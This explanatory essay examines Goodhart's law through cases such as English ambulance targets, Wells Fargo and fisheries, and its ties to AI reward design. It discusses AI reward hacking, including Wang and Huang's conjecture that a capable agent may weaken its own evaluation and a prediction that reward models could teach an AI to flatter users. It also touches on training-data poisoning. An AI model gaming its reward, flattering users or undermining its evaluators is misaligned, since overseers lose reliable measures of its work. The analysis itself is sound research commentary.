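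However, the investigators estimated that the most dramatic corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6 per cent, whereas results had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. The comparison with Wales also suggests that much of the improvement was real. Wales had the same target, almost the same deadline and a similar way of classifying calls, but it didn't publicly rank its services. It never reached 75 per cent, and it still missed the target after lowering it to 65 per cent in 2004 and 60 per cent in 2005. Scotland and Northern Ireland also reached fewer than 60 per cent of these calls in time, but they are a weaker comparison because their deadlines were later.

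Faster ambulance arrival matters a great deal to some patients. In Scottish data from the 1990s, only 6 per cent of people whom ambulances reached within 14 minutes of a cardiac arrest survived to leave hospital. Researchers estimated that survival would rise to between 8 and 10 per cent if crews arrived within eight or five minutes. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) argued that targets had brought real improvements in care, against James Gubb's view that they had distracted from underlying problems. The ambulance figures support Bevan on response times to category A calls, but they don't show how many more patients survived.

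Later evidence shows more clearly how the target tied up scarce vehicles. By 2012 the eight-minute target covered two groups of life-threatening calls. Red 1 included patients whose hearts had stopped, and Red 2 included strokes and heart attacks. The National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017) concluded that most Red 2 patients got no clinical benefit from an arrival within eight minutes. But to meet the target, services sent ambulances before they knew what was wrong, or sent several to one patient and recalled those least likely to arrive first. Individual services recalled at least one vehicle in 4 to 46 per cent of incidents in 2015–16.

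An ambulance sent to a patient who doesn't need it can't go to another who does, so this practice does more harm as ambulances become scarcer. Between 2011–12 and 2015–16, calls and transfers from the non-emergency telephone line rose by 30 per cent, while income for urgent and emergency work rose by only 16 per cent. The number of services meeting the Red 2 target fell from nine in 2012–13 to one in 2015–16. Slow turnarounds at hospitals also reduced capacity, taking up about 500,000 hours of crews' time in 2015–16. Five of the eight patient outcomes that the National Audit Office examined improved nationally, though it did not attribute this to the target.

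In 2017, NHS England announced a new system for judging ambulance services. According to the East of England Ambulance Service, services must now reach the most urgent patients in seven minutes on average, and within 15 minutes at least nine times out of ten. Under an average, services gain no special advantage by arriving just before a cut-off, and the 15-minute limit discourages very long waits. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, Wankhade, Murphy and Heath said the new system had somewhat improved how England judges its ambulance services, but that response times still dominate.

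### Wells Fargo's sales targets

The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch employees demanding targets for the number of accounts and other products they sold, and paid bonuses for meeting them. In September 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank 100 million dollars because employees had opened accounts without customers' permission. In its own analysis of 2011 to 2015, the bank identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorised. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices and dropped its product sales targets for branch staff that autumn.

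The number of accounts was the proxy reward, and getting the customer's consent was not rewarded. Persuading someone to open a useful account takes much longer than opening one without asking, so a shortage of time gave employees a reason to skip the persuasion. This case fits the multi-task model only loosely and is closer to the bred cobras, because many of the extra accounts had no value to anyone. Unlike England's ambulances, the bank had no similar counterpart without the targets, so the figures can't separate the effect of the targets from that of poor supervision.

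### An AI reward as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this economic work to AI by comparing a reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify everything that matters. Similarly, designers of AI rewards can't think of everything, their engineering time costs money, and they don't know how to turn some of their wishes into a reward that a machine can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in a reward are normal and largely unavoidable.

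The multi-task argument also applies to designing rewards for a self-driving car. A designer can fairly easily reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward it for letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for quick arrival could overwhelm the weak and unreliable reward for cooperation. The designer may therefore do better to reward quick arrival less strongly than the measurements would allow, or in some cases to leave an easily measured result out of the reward.

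However, an AI agent may lack the reasons that Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers have to care about things their contracts leave out. Suppose someone hires a person to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the person walks around the vase because breaking it might lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a feeling of guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid it. Laws and social norms fill the gaps in human contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need some way to consult those laws and norms.

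A fixed wage works for a similar reason, since it relies on the worker's willingness to follow the employer's wishes when no money is at stake. How well weak incentives would work for an AI agent depends on whether training has given it a similar disposition.

### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, represent that disposition with a number. The quality of an agent's work has several dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and politeness. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, resources are limited and the reward covers only some of what matters. The agent divides its effort between the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The designer gives dimension *i* a true weight *wᵢ*, and the evaluation rewards each measured dimension with a weight *rᵢ*. The agent then behaves as if it used these effective weights:

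- measured dimension: λ*rᵢ* + (1 − λ)*wᵢ*
- unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)*wᵢ*

Wang and Huang call λ the alignment gap. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's goals, drives the agent's behaviour. At 0 the agent would share the designer's priorities exactly, and at 1 it would care only about its score.

They prove that the agent gives an unmeasured dimension no more effort than the designer would want, and that the overall outcome is worse than the best possible. The second result needs a condition that their statement leaves out. If one task is so valuable that the best plan gives it all the effort, and the evaluation measures that task, the agent may follow the best plan.

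An example with two equally valuable tasks shows how the size of the budget matters. Effort *e* on either task produces a value of ln(1 + *e*). The evaluation measures one task and rewards it at its true weight of 1. The alignment gap is 0.5, so the agent gives the unmeasured task half its true weight. Dividing effort equally is always best. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for tasks that produce √*e* instead.

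| Value of effort *e* | Budget | Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task | Total value | Best possible value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + *e*) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3.47 | 3.58 | 3% |
| ln(1 + *e*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 15% |
| √*e* | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 4.47 | 5% |
| √*e* | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 5% |

With logarithmic returns, cutting the budget from 10 to 1 makes the agent drop the unmeasured task completely, and the loss rises from 3 to 15 per cent. The absolute loss is about 0.12 in both cases, but the total is smaller with the lower budget. Fifteen per cent is the largest loss possible in this example. With a budget of 0.5, the loss falls to 9 per cent, because returns have barely begun to diminish at such low effort and it matters less which task gets it.

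With square-root returns, the agent gives the unmeasured task a fifth of the budget and loses 5 per cent, whatever the size of the budget. It never abandons the task because the first bit of effort on a neglected task is extremely productive. Scarcity therefore makes the distortion worse only for some kinds of work. Neither version can produce the unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because a neglected task here is never worth less than zero.

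### Predicting the distortion

Wang and Huang predict where an agent will put too much effort by dividing each dimension's effective weight by its true weight. They call the result the distortion index. In the example, the index is 1 for the measured task and 0.5 for the other. They suggest that developers calculate it before releasing a model. Developers can find the reward weights by calculating how the reward model's score changes with each dimension, and estimate the true weights by asking experts or users.

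For example, human raters may struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one. A reward model trained on their judgements will then give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index predicts that an AI optimised for that reward will flatter users.

A measured dimension with an index below 1 can still get too much effort, although Wang and Huang state that it will get too little. If the reward weight in the logarithmic example falls from 1 to 0.9, the measured task's index is 0.95, but it still gets 6.9 of the 10 units when it should get 5. The task's index has to be compared with those of the tasks it competes with. Even then, a higher index reliably means more effort only if the tasks are equally valuable and respond to effort in the same way. The developer must also be able to list the unmeasured dimensions, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first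 remedy.

Much of the result follows from what Wang and Huang assume about the agent. They say no alignment researcher should deny their basic axioms, such as limited resources and incomplete evaluation. But the proof also needs the formula for the effective weights and an alignment gap above zero. Together, these two assumptions mean that the agent undervalues unmeasured work relative to measured work, and the theorem derives what happens to its effort. Wang and Huang don't claim that an agent calculates such weights, only that its behaviour fits them. They suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no experiments and leave such tests to future work.

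### Does evaluation fall behind as agents get more tools?

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when AI agents can use many tools, such as a web browser, a database and a payment system. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go wrong, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since the agent may pass the wrong output from one to the other. If every pair interacts, *T* tools create at least *T* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, which is 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred.

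If a developer can run three checks for each tool, the checks cover 55 per cent of the dimensions with ten tools but only 6 per cent with a hundred. More generally, the covered share falls towards zero as tools are added if the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This follows from the assumptions, but it counts every dimension equally, although a hundred new ways to fail may matter less than one existing one.

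A single judgement of the finished task could reflect all these interactions at once. Wang and Huang argue that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But the designer's objective in their own model is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would divide its effort perfectly. The difficulty is finding a score that reflects every dimension in the right proportion.

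Distortion does not always grow as coverage falls. Wang and Huang claim that it must, citing their main theorem, but the theorem does not establish this. If the square-root example had 101 equally valuable tasks instead of two, with still only one measured, coverage would fall from a half to about 1 per cent, but the loss would also fall, from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The agent would still spend four times as much effort on the measured task as on any other, but this would take little away from each of the remaining hundred. More tools could still do serious harm if the evaluation rewards a few results very strongly or if the unmeasured results are essential. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model different numbers of tools and checking the quality of work that the evaluation does not cover, which would test their prediction directly.

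Wang and Huang also suggest that a sufficiently capable agent might spend some of its effort making the evaluation less effective, for instance by producing work that is too complex to assess. At low capability, real work would raise the agent's score more. As returns to real work diminish, weakening the evaluation might eventually raise it more, and further gains in capability could then leave the designer worse off. This is a conjecture. It needs the extra assumption that evaluation never becomes more effective as agents grow more capable, and Wang and Huang have not proved that the advantage of weakening the evaluation grows steadily enough to produce a single turning point.

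## Why do agents with separate rewards overuse what they share?

Measuring each agent's own work better would reduce the neglect in the multi-task models, but it would not help the delivery robot that waits for a charger, because each robot's reward leaves out the harm it does to other robots. Economists worked out the effects of this kind of omission by studying fisheries.

### Gordon's fishery

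In the summer of 1951 the economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for the Canadian government. In several fisheries, particularly lobster, the number of traps and fishermen had risen substantially, but landings had not risen in years. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces how he turned this observation into a general theory.

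People deciding whether to start fishing look at the average catch per boat, because a newcomer can expect to catch roughly that much. But each newcomer leaves fewer fish for everyone else, so the total catch rises by less than the average. People keep joining until the average catch just covers the cost of fishing. A single owner would stop adding boats much earlier, when one more boat would add less to the total catch than it cost.

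Economists use the word "rent" for the surplus that the single owner would earn. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people described as depletion or overexploitation of the sea reflected the fact that its resources yield no rent.

The numbers below are invented. A day's fishing costs 3 per boat, and when *X* boats go out, each catches fish worth 15 − *X*.

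| Boats | Total catch | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| 7 | 56 | 21 | 35 |
| 9 | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| 12 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Nine boats catch no more than six, so the extra three add nothing, much like the extra lobster traps. If anyone may fish, boats keep joining until there are twelve, which together catch less than six would. As Gordon also concluded, the surplus is largest with fewer boats than the largest catch requires. A fishery can therefore waste a great deal of money without wiping out the fish.

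### A game with a shared resource

Each boat in this example makes a profit of 12 − *X*. Now suppose a fixed number of agents share the resource and each chooses how much to use. Agent *i* uses *xᵢ* units and earns *xᵢ*(12 − *X*), where *X* is the agents' total use. The social optimum, meaning the choices that give the group the highest total value, is *X* = 6, which is worth 36.

Suppose three agents start there, each using 2 units and earning 12. If one takes a third unit, the return on every unit falls from 6 to 5. That agent now earns 15, and the other two earn 10 each. It gains 3 and the others lose 4 in total, so taking the third unit is self-prioritising behaviour.

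The other two agents can reason the same way. Each agent earns most when its own use equals the return per unit, *xᵢ* = 12 − *X*, because beyond that point an extra unit lowers the return on its existing units by more than it brings in. Three identical agents reach this point when each uses 3 units. If one of them then switched to 2 or 4 units, it would earn 8 instead of 9. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

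With *n* identical agents, each uses 12/(*n* + 1) units in equilibrium.

| Agents | Use by each | Total use | Earnings of each | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| 3, able to use at most 2 each | 2 | 6 | 12 | 36 |

The total falls as the number of agents rises, because each agent then holds a smaller share of the units and so bears a smaller share of the damage from adding another unit.

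In the last row, the three agents can use at most 6 units in total. Each takes as much as it can, which is also best for the group, so the resource is abundant for these agents. This abundance is slightly weaker than in the depot with four chargers, where one robot's long charge did not harm the others. Here, when an agent takes a second unit, the other two lose 4 in total, but it gains 5.

### Hardin's pasture

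The American ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised this problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where he imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from selling it, but the damage from the extra overgrazing is shared among all the herdsmen. He gains more than he loses, so he keeps adding animals. Every other herdsman does the same, and together they ruin the pasture.

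The third unit in the game works in the same way. It brings in 5 and lowers the return on the six units already in use by 1 each. The agent that adds it keeps the whole 5 but bears only 2 of the 6 in lost returns.

Hardin's own figures don't quite produce a tragedy. If an animal is worth 1 and the damage it does adds up to 1, the herdsmen as a group break even, and they lose only if the damage exceeds the animal's value. Hardin also claimed that each herdsman must increase his herd "without limit", but an agent in the game stops at 3 units because part of the damage falls on itself. Three agents together still keep three-quarters of the best possible value. Hardin's prediction of ruin fits Gordon's fishery better, because new boats can always join.

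Hardin saw that the harm depends on scarcity. He wrote that a common pasture might work well for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease kept the numbers of people and animals low. In his view, whether an act is right depends on the state of the system at the time. He gave the example of a plainsman in the early nineteenth century, who could kill a bison and eat only the tongue without being wasteful in any important sense. By 1968, when only a few thousand bison were left, the same act would have been wasteful. He applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something harmful into a shared resource instead of taking something out.

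Karpoff (2021) argues that Hardin's account is influential but conceptually flawed. In Karpoff's reading, Hardin blamed free choice in a finite world and therefore favoured coercion, while Gordon and other economists had already traced the problem to open access. The game supports Gordon's explanation, because a single owner facing the same limit would use 6 units. Gordon's argument later led governments to give fishers tradable rights to a share of the catch.

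Hardin accepted that private property can protect a pasture, but he argued that nobody can easily fence the air or the sea, so these need laws or taxes instead. He called such measures "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

### When the resource grows back

Each round of the game is separate, but fish left in the sea can breed, so how many users leave there depends partly on how much they care about the future.

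Suppose two users share a stock of fish, and whatever they leave at the end of the year grows by 30 per cent. The benefit to each user is the natural logarithm of its catch. A benefit next year counts β times as much as the same benefit now, so a higher β means more patience. A joint owner acting for both users would leave a fraction β of the stock. Separate users leave only β/(2 − β), because each does best by taking a fraction 1 − β of what the other leaves. The table shows what happens to a stock of 100 after one year.

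| Patience (β) | Joint owner | Two separate users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 117 | 106 |
| 0.8 | 104 | 87 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 70 |

Separate users always leave too few fish, because the other user will catch some of what they leave. If they are very patient, the stock still grows. At a patience level of 0.8, they run down a stock that a joint owner would have built up. At 0.7, even a joint owner runs it down, and separate users do so faster. So whether the stock grows or shrinks does not prove whether users are cooperating.

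This example simplifies the model in *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), where two users both affect the fish population and each takes account of the other. According to Akao and Sorger (2012), the stock in that model settles above zero but below the level the users would choose together.

Later work found that users do not always take too much. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied users whose choices depend only on the present state of the resource, so nobody can punish anyone for past behaviour. Even without the threat of punishment, the users in one example take too little. This could happen if each expects the other to fish heavily once the stock falls below some level, and so keeps the stock well above that level. But Dutta and Sundaram proved that the users' payoffs are always worse than they could be.

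*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that such games have infinitely many equilibria if the resource is productive enough. The equilibria it constructs all lead to overuse, but some first keep the stock close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough users, everyone taking as much as possible straight away is also an equilibrium. We therefore can't use the theory to predict what a group will do unless we know what its members expect of each other.

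A sudden change in conditions can also ruin an unmanaged commons. In a model by the economist Partha Dasgupta and colleagues, this can happen when the resource's productivity crashes, the population surges or the cost of harvesting falls.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, calculated how scarcity and patience combine in a simulated energy reserve. Four households share the reserve and, after using their own supplies, need 11 kilowatt-hours from it each round. The reserve refills fastest when half full, and the researchers tested four values for this maximum rate, between 13.75 and 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round. If need exceeds the refill rate, the households can still protect the reserve by switching off some appliances or sharing surplus energy. Otherwise they must later buy power from the grid, which the calculation treats as twice as bad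 per kilowatt-hour as switching something off.

When the fastest refill rate at least matched the need, self-interested households kept the reserve at least half full at the end of every round, whether β was 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. When the fastest refill rate was below the need, they still did so at 0.95 and 0.99. But at 0.90 they let the reserve fall an average of 36 per cent below the half-full level under mild scarcity and 58 per cent below it under more severe scarcity. In these calculations, households therefore depleted the reserve only when refills were scarce and they were impatient (β = 0.90).

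A benefit ten rounds away counts for 35 per cent of its full value at 0.90 and 60 per cent at 0.95. The exact threshold applies only to this simulation, which limited each household to a simple fixed policy and searched for an approximate equilibrium. At 0.95, a joint owner sustained the reserve in every condition, so it could have survived. At 0.90, however, impatience might have led a joint owner to run it down too, as in the last row of the fish example. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also ran the simulation with LLM agents, which did not necessarily behave like the households whose policies were calculated.

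### How users protect what they share

Users who meet repeatedly can respond to each other's past behaviour. Suppose the three agents in the 12 − *X* game agree to use 2 units each, and to return permanently to 3 units each if anyone takes more. An agent that breaks the agreement does best to take 4 units, which earns it 16 instead of 12 in that round, but it then earns 9 instead of 12 in every later round. Breaking the agreement is not worthwhile if each round counts at least 4/7 (about 0.57) as much as the one before. With eleven agents this threshold rises to 0.77, so agents in larger groups must give more weight to future rounds for the threat to work.

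The threat also requires users to notice that someone has broken the agreement, and carrying it out punishes everyone for one user's offence. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied what real communities do. Her group found none that relied on such a permanent punishment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise her work as showing that communities can sustain shared resources through monitoring, penalties that grow with repeated offences, and rules made at several levels. Successful groups also tended to define clearly who could use the resource and to let most of the people affected help change the rules.

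Many groups limit their use of a shared resource without a government or a private owner. Ostrom's colleagues compared published case studies of irrigation systems and found that 18 of the 25 run by farmers performed well. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. These cases came from studies that happened to contain enough detail, so we can't use them to estimate how often users succeed in general. But they do show that users can sometimes save a shared resource themselves.

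Laboratory experiments help explain the difference. In one, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one whose return fell as the group put more into it. The payoffs had the same form as in the 12 − *X* game. The group would have earned most with 36 tokens in the shared investment, and the Nash equilibrium was 64. Groups that could not communicate invested even more than 64. When the experimenters let them talk, they overused the shared investment less and earned more, even though nobody could enforce their agreements.

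Ostrom's communities differed from Hardin's pasture because their members had rules and could see who broke them. Their penalties were arguably a form of the mutual coercion Hardin recommended, though the users often designed and enforced them themselves. Hardin's bleaker prediction holds best for strangers who cannot talk, make rules or punish anyone.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

Whether overuse of a shared resource is an example of Goodhart's law depends on whose goal the rewards are supposed to serve.

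Suppose one operator owns all three agents in the 12 − *X* game and wants the highest total earnings. It rewards each agent for its own earnings because the three amounts add up to that total. Each reward is a proxy for the total. While total use is below 6, an agent that raises its own earnings by using more also raises the total. Above 6, using more can raise the agent's own earnings while lowering the total. This fits the broad modern meaning of Goodhart's law. It also resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's incomplete reward, where the other agents' earnings are the attributes left out of the reward.

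Even so, the failure looks different from the one in their recommender system, where the proxy reward kept rising as the overall outcome fell. When three agents overuse a resource, their own scores fall too, from 12 to 9, so an operator watching the scores could see the damage. If the agents always used equal amounts, each would earn exactly a third of the total, and past data would show a perfect correlation between its earnings and the total. Strathern's sentence therefore does not quite apply, because each agent's earnings remain a good measure of how the group is doing even though they are a bad target for an agent that can change only its own use.

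Now suppose the three agents are fishing families. Earnings are what each family actually wants, and nobody chose them to represent the good of the group. What is good for each family conflicts with what is good for all three, even though there is no proxy that could fail. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly distinguish failures inside a single agent, such as a badly specified reward, from failures that arise when several agents each follow their own objective.

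The two cases differ in what would happen if every agent were rewarded for exactly what its owner wants. The single operator would reward all three agents for the total, and none of them would then gain by pushing use above 6. Difference rewards and tolls can have a similar effect. Nothing would change for the families, because their rewards already matched what each family wanted. They need an agreement, a rule or a payment between them.

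They may also disagree about how to share the gains. If one family uses 4 units and the others use 2 each, the total is only 32, but the first family earns 16, which it prefers to the 12 it would get from an equal share of the best total. A single owner of all three boats would not care which boat earned the money.

Some cases involve both a Goodhart failure and a conflict of interest. A government might leave fishing to private firms because it expects their profits to add up to a benefit for the country. The government is using profit as a proxy for public benefit, although the firms are not. If the firms overfish, that is a Goodhart failure for the government's policy and an ordinary conflict of interest for the firms. Similarly, a company that runs several software agents on its own servers can change all their rewards, but it can't change the rewards of agents that belong to rival customers.

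### The British gilt crisis of 2022

In September 2022 many British pension funds came under pressure to sell the same assets at the same time. Cunliffe (2022), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described the episode in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee.

The assets were gilts, which are British government bonds. Pension schemes that promised members a fixed income hold long-term gilts because the value of these bonds moves roughly in line with the cost of those promises. Many schemes invest through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to buy more gilts than the schemes could otherwise afford. Each fund keeps a cushion, which is the value of its gilts minus its debt. When gilt prices fall, lenders demand more collateral, and the fund must either sell gilts or ask its pension schemes for money.

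For example, a fund with gilts worth 100 and a debt of 50 has a cushion of 50. If gilts lose 30 per cent of their value, the cushion shrinks to 20. To get back to owing half the value of its gilts, the fund must raise 15 from its schemes or sell gilts worth 30. If its sale lowers the price by another 5 per cent, a second fund in the same position loses 3.5 of its remaining 20. The funds share the market's capacity to absorb sales. One fund can normally sell without much effect on the others, but that capacity becomes scarce when many have to sell at once.

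The government announced a package of economic measures on Friday 23 September. By Monday evening the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by more than 0.8 percentage points, so their price had fallen. LDI managers warned the Bank that worsening conditions would force them to sell. Taken at face value, their warnings implied extra sales of at least £50 billion in a short time, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. Funds that pooled money from many small pension schemes struggled most, because they could not collect new capital quickly enough. Some funds had already tried to sell gilts and failed.

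On Tuesday evening, managers told the Bank that several funds would probably soon owe more than they owned. The next day the Bank promised to buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point. The Bank was prepared to buy about £5 billion a day but bought only £3.7 billion in the first six operations, which Cunliffe attributed partly to the market's confidence that the Bank would step in if necessary. The measures ended on 14 October (Bailey, 2022, *Measures to restore gilt market functioning*). Most of the gilts the Bank bought had come from LDI managers, according to a later letter by Cunliffe reported in Pensions Age's *Risk of LDI funds triggering 'fire sale' in gilt markets 'significantly reduced'*.

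The letter of 5 October gives strong evidence that the funds were under pressure, but weaker evidence of how much they harmed each other. Yields first rose for reasons other than the funds' sales, and Cunliffe described the full spiral of forced sales and falling prices mainly as what would have happened if the Bank had not acted. The fall in yields on 28 September doesn't show how much the funds' sales had pushed yields up, because a promise to buy bonds should raise their price whatever made it fall. The letter was also the Bank's defence of its own decision to act.

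This was mostly a conflict between separate obligations, since each fund had its own lenders and pension schemes. But the lenders also used a proxy, because they judged a fund by its collateral and not by the health of the scheme behind it. Higher yields reduce the present cost of future pensions, so a scheme could become better off overall while its LDI fund ran out of collateral and had to sell. The lenders had good reason to look at collateral, since it protected them if the fund failed.

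Stress tests and the funds' risk management had generally covered rises in yields of at most one percentage point in such a short time, but the 30-year yield rose by 1.6 points in a few days. Larger cushions would have helped, but no fund had a reason to hold one as large as the market needed. A fund that holds a larger cushion gives up some of its returns, while part of the benefit goes to other funds, which no longer have to compete with its forced sales.

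## What happens when agents compete on the same score?

In the fishing and pension fund examples, agents harmed each other by drawing on the same resource. Agents can also compete for a prize that goes to whoever scores highest, such as a customer, a job, a grant or a voter's attention. The prize is then the scarce resource, and an agent that spends an hour on something the score leaves out may lose the whole prize.

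### Selection without gaming

Suppose a courier company employs eight couriers who work equally fast but spend different amounts of time each day on careful handling. Two spend no time on it, two spend one hour, two spend two hours and two spend three, so the average is 1.5 hours. Each year the company keeps the four who delivered the most parcels and hires four newcomers, and each newcomer learns the job from a different one of those four. The average falls to half an hour in the second year and to zero in the third.

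No courier in this example changes how they work, and none needs to know how the company ranks them. Real couriers also differ in speed and knowledge of the streets, so selection would remove the careful ones more slowly. It might not remove them at all if customers complained about broken parcels and the company counted the complaints.

Smaldino and McElreath modelled the same process in science, where researchers compete on how much they publish. They assumed that some methods produce more papers but are less rigorous, and that successful researchers pass their methods on. The less rigorous methods took over under most plausible conditions, even though no scientist in the model changed methods in response to incentives. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, notes that the model leaves out that individual scientists want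 to do good science.

### Can intrinsic motivation stop the drift?

Braganza built a model to find out how much difference that wish can make. It combines selection by score with multi-task incentives, an idea from economics. The numbers below come from an earlier version, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018).

Each agent has a way of working, which the model represents as an angle θ. At 0° the agent works purely for its score, and at a larger angle, *ga*, it works purely for the goal. With effort *e*, its results are:

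- score: *e* × cos θ
- contribution to the goal: *e* × cos(*ga* − θ)

The angle *ga* measures how good the proxy is. If *ga* is 45°, an agent that cares only about its score still contributes 0.71 to the goal for each unit of effort. At 90° the agent contributes nothing, and at larger angles it does harm.

A threshold separates winners from losers. The level of competition, *c*, is the share of agents that fall below it, so at *c* = 0.9 only the top tenth win. Agents gain from being above the threshold, and a shortfall counts 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. They also gain from contributing to the goal, in proportion to their intrinsic motivation. Their effort, *e*, reduces their total by *e*² divided by their talent. In every round, each agent adjusts its effort, and then each loser may be removed. A newcomer replaces each removed agent and copies the angle of a randomly chosen winner,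 with a small random change.

Braganza ran the model for 10,000 rounds with *ga* at 45°. At every level of competition, the average angle moved towards the score but stopped before reaching 0°. Stronger competition mainly made the angle reach its stopping point sooner. The stopping point depended on the quality of the proxy and the strength of intrinsic motivation.

A simplified calculation, which is not Braganza's, shows why the drift stops. If an agent has a talent of 10 and values a point of score and a point of contribution equally, its best effort is 5 × (cos θ + cos(45° − θ)).

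| Angle | Effort | Score | Contribution to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (score only) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 34° | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 45° (goal only) | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

The agent at 11° has the highest score. It works harder than the agent at 0° because more of its work serves the goal it cares about, and turning 11° away from the score wastes only 2 per cent of its effort. Selection by score therefore favours 11°, although 34° would be best for the goal. Selection would favour about 15° if agents cared twice as much about the goal, and 0° if they did not care about it at all, which is the result Smaldino and McElreath found.

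In one variant, Braganza let agents choose their angle as well as their effort. The average angle then settled about twice as far from 0°, so intrinsic motivation has more effect when people have some control over their methods. Although every agent knew and valued the goal, the group still stayed closer to the score than to the goal, a result Braganza calls lock-in.

Competition also did some good in the model, because it made agents work harder and helped talented ones succeed. In the first 100 rounds, the contribution to the goal rose with competition up to about *c* = 0.4. Beyond that, more agents gave up as competition increased, and those whose methods served the goal tended to give up first. Over 10,000 rounds, the best level of competition was only about *c* = 0.2.

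Braganza compared the model's patterns of effort with those in laboratory contests but did not fit the model to any real profession, so levels such as 0.2 have no direct practical meaning. The model also keeps intrinsic motivation constant. If years of competition made people care less about their work, their methods would shift further towards raising the score.

### Manheim's five failures

Agents that compete for a prize can also affect each other directly. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes five ways in which an agent that could otherwise do well harms its own goal because of what other agents do.

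Accidental steering happens when several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. For example, two sellers on Amazon used programs that based their prices on each other's, and the price of an ordinary biology book rose to tens of millions of dollars. If, for instance, one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 per cent more, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, and a 50-dollar book passes 10 million dollars after 58 rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

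In a coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Manheim's example is research funding. Scientists may all benefit from each other's discoveries, but applying for grants takes time away from their research. Suppose a fund of 100 goes to laboratories in proportion to what each spends on its application, and each wants to keep as much money as possible.

| Laboratories | Each spends on its application | Each receives | Left for research, all laboratories |
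|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

These are the Nash equilibria. With ten laboratories, applications use up 90 per cent of the fund. If the laboratories all agreed to spend 1 instead of 9, each would still receive 10, and the total left for research would rise from 10 to 90. The applications only affect who gets the money, so most of the spending is wasted for the group as a whole.

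The other three failures involve an opponent. In adversarial misalignment, the opponent knows how its victim makes decisions and steers it into a mistake. Some traders, for example, buy or sell in a way that leads others to expect a price movement, then profit when they join in. These trades are real, but the victim misreads them. Input spoofing uses false evidence instead, as when a trader places orders and quickly cancels them, or a seller posts fake reviews of its own product. Hiding true evidence can have a similar effect, as when a seller discourages dissatisfied customers from leaving reviews.

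Goal co-option means that the opponent interferes with part of the victim's own system, such as its reward, data or output. For example, an attacker who changes a limited number of labels in a program's training data can make the program much less accurate.

When prizes are scarce, agents have a reason to try the last three, because lowering a rival's score can help an agent as much as raising its own. Manheim's cases show that these failures can happen, but not how often. In 2019 Manheim thought the failures seen so far had caused little disruption, but expected worse as more capable systems came into use.

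### Training language models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when training rewards a language model for winning people over. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the message they preferred and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the message most of the audience chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's explanations.

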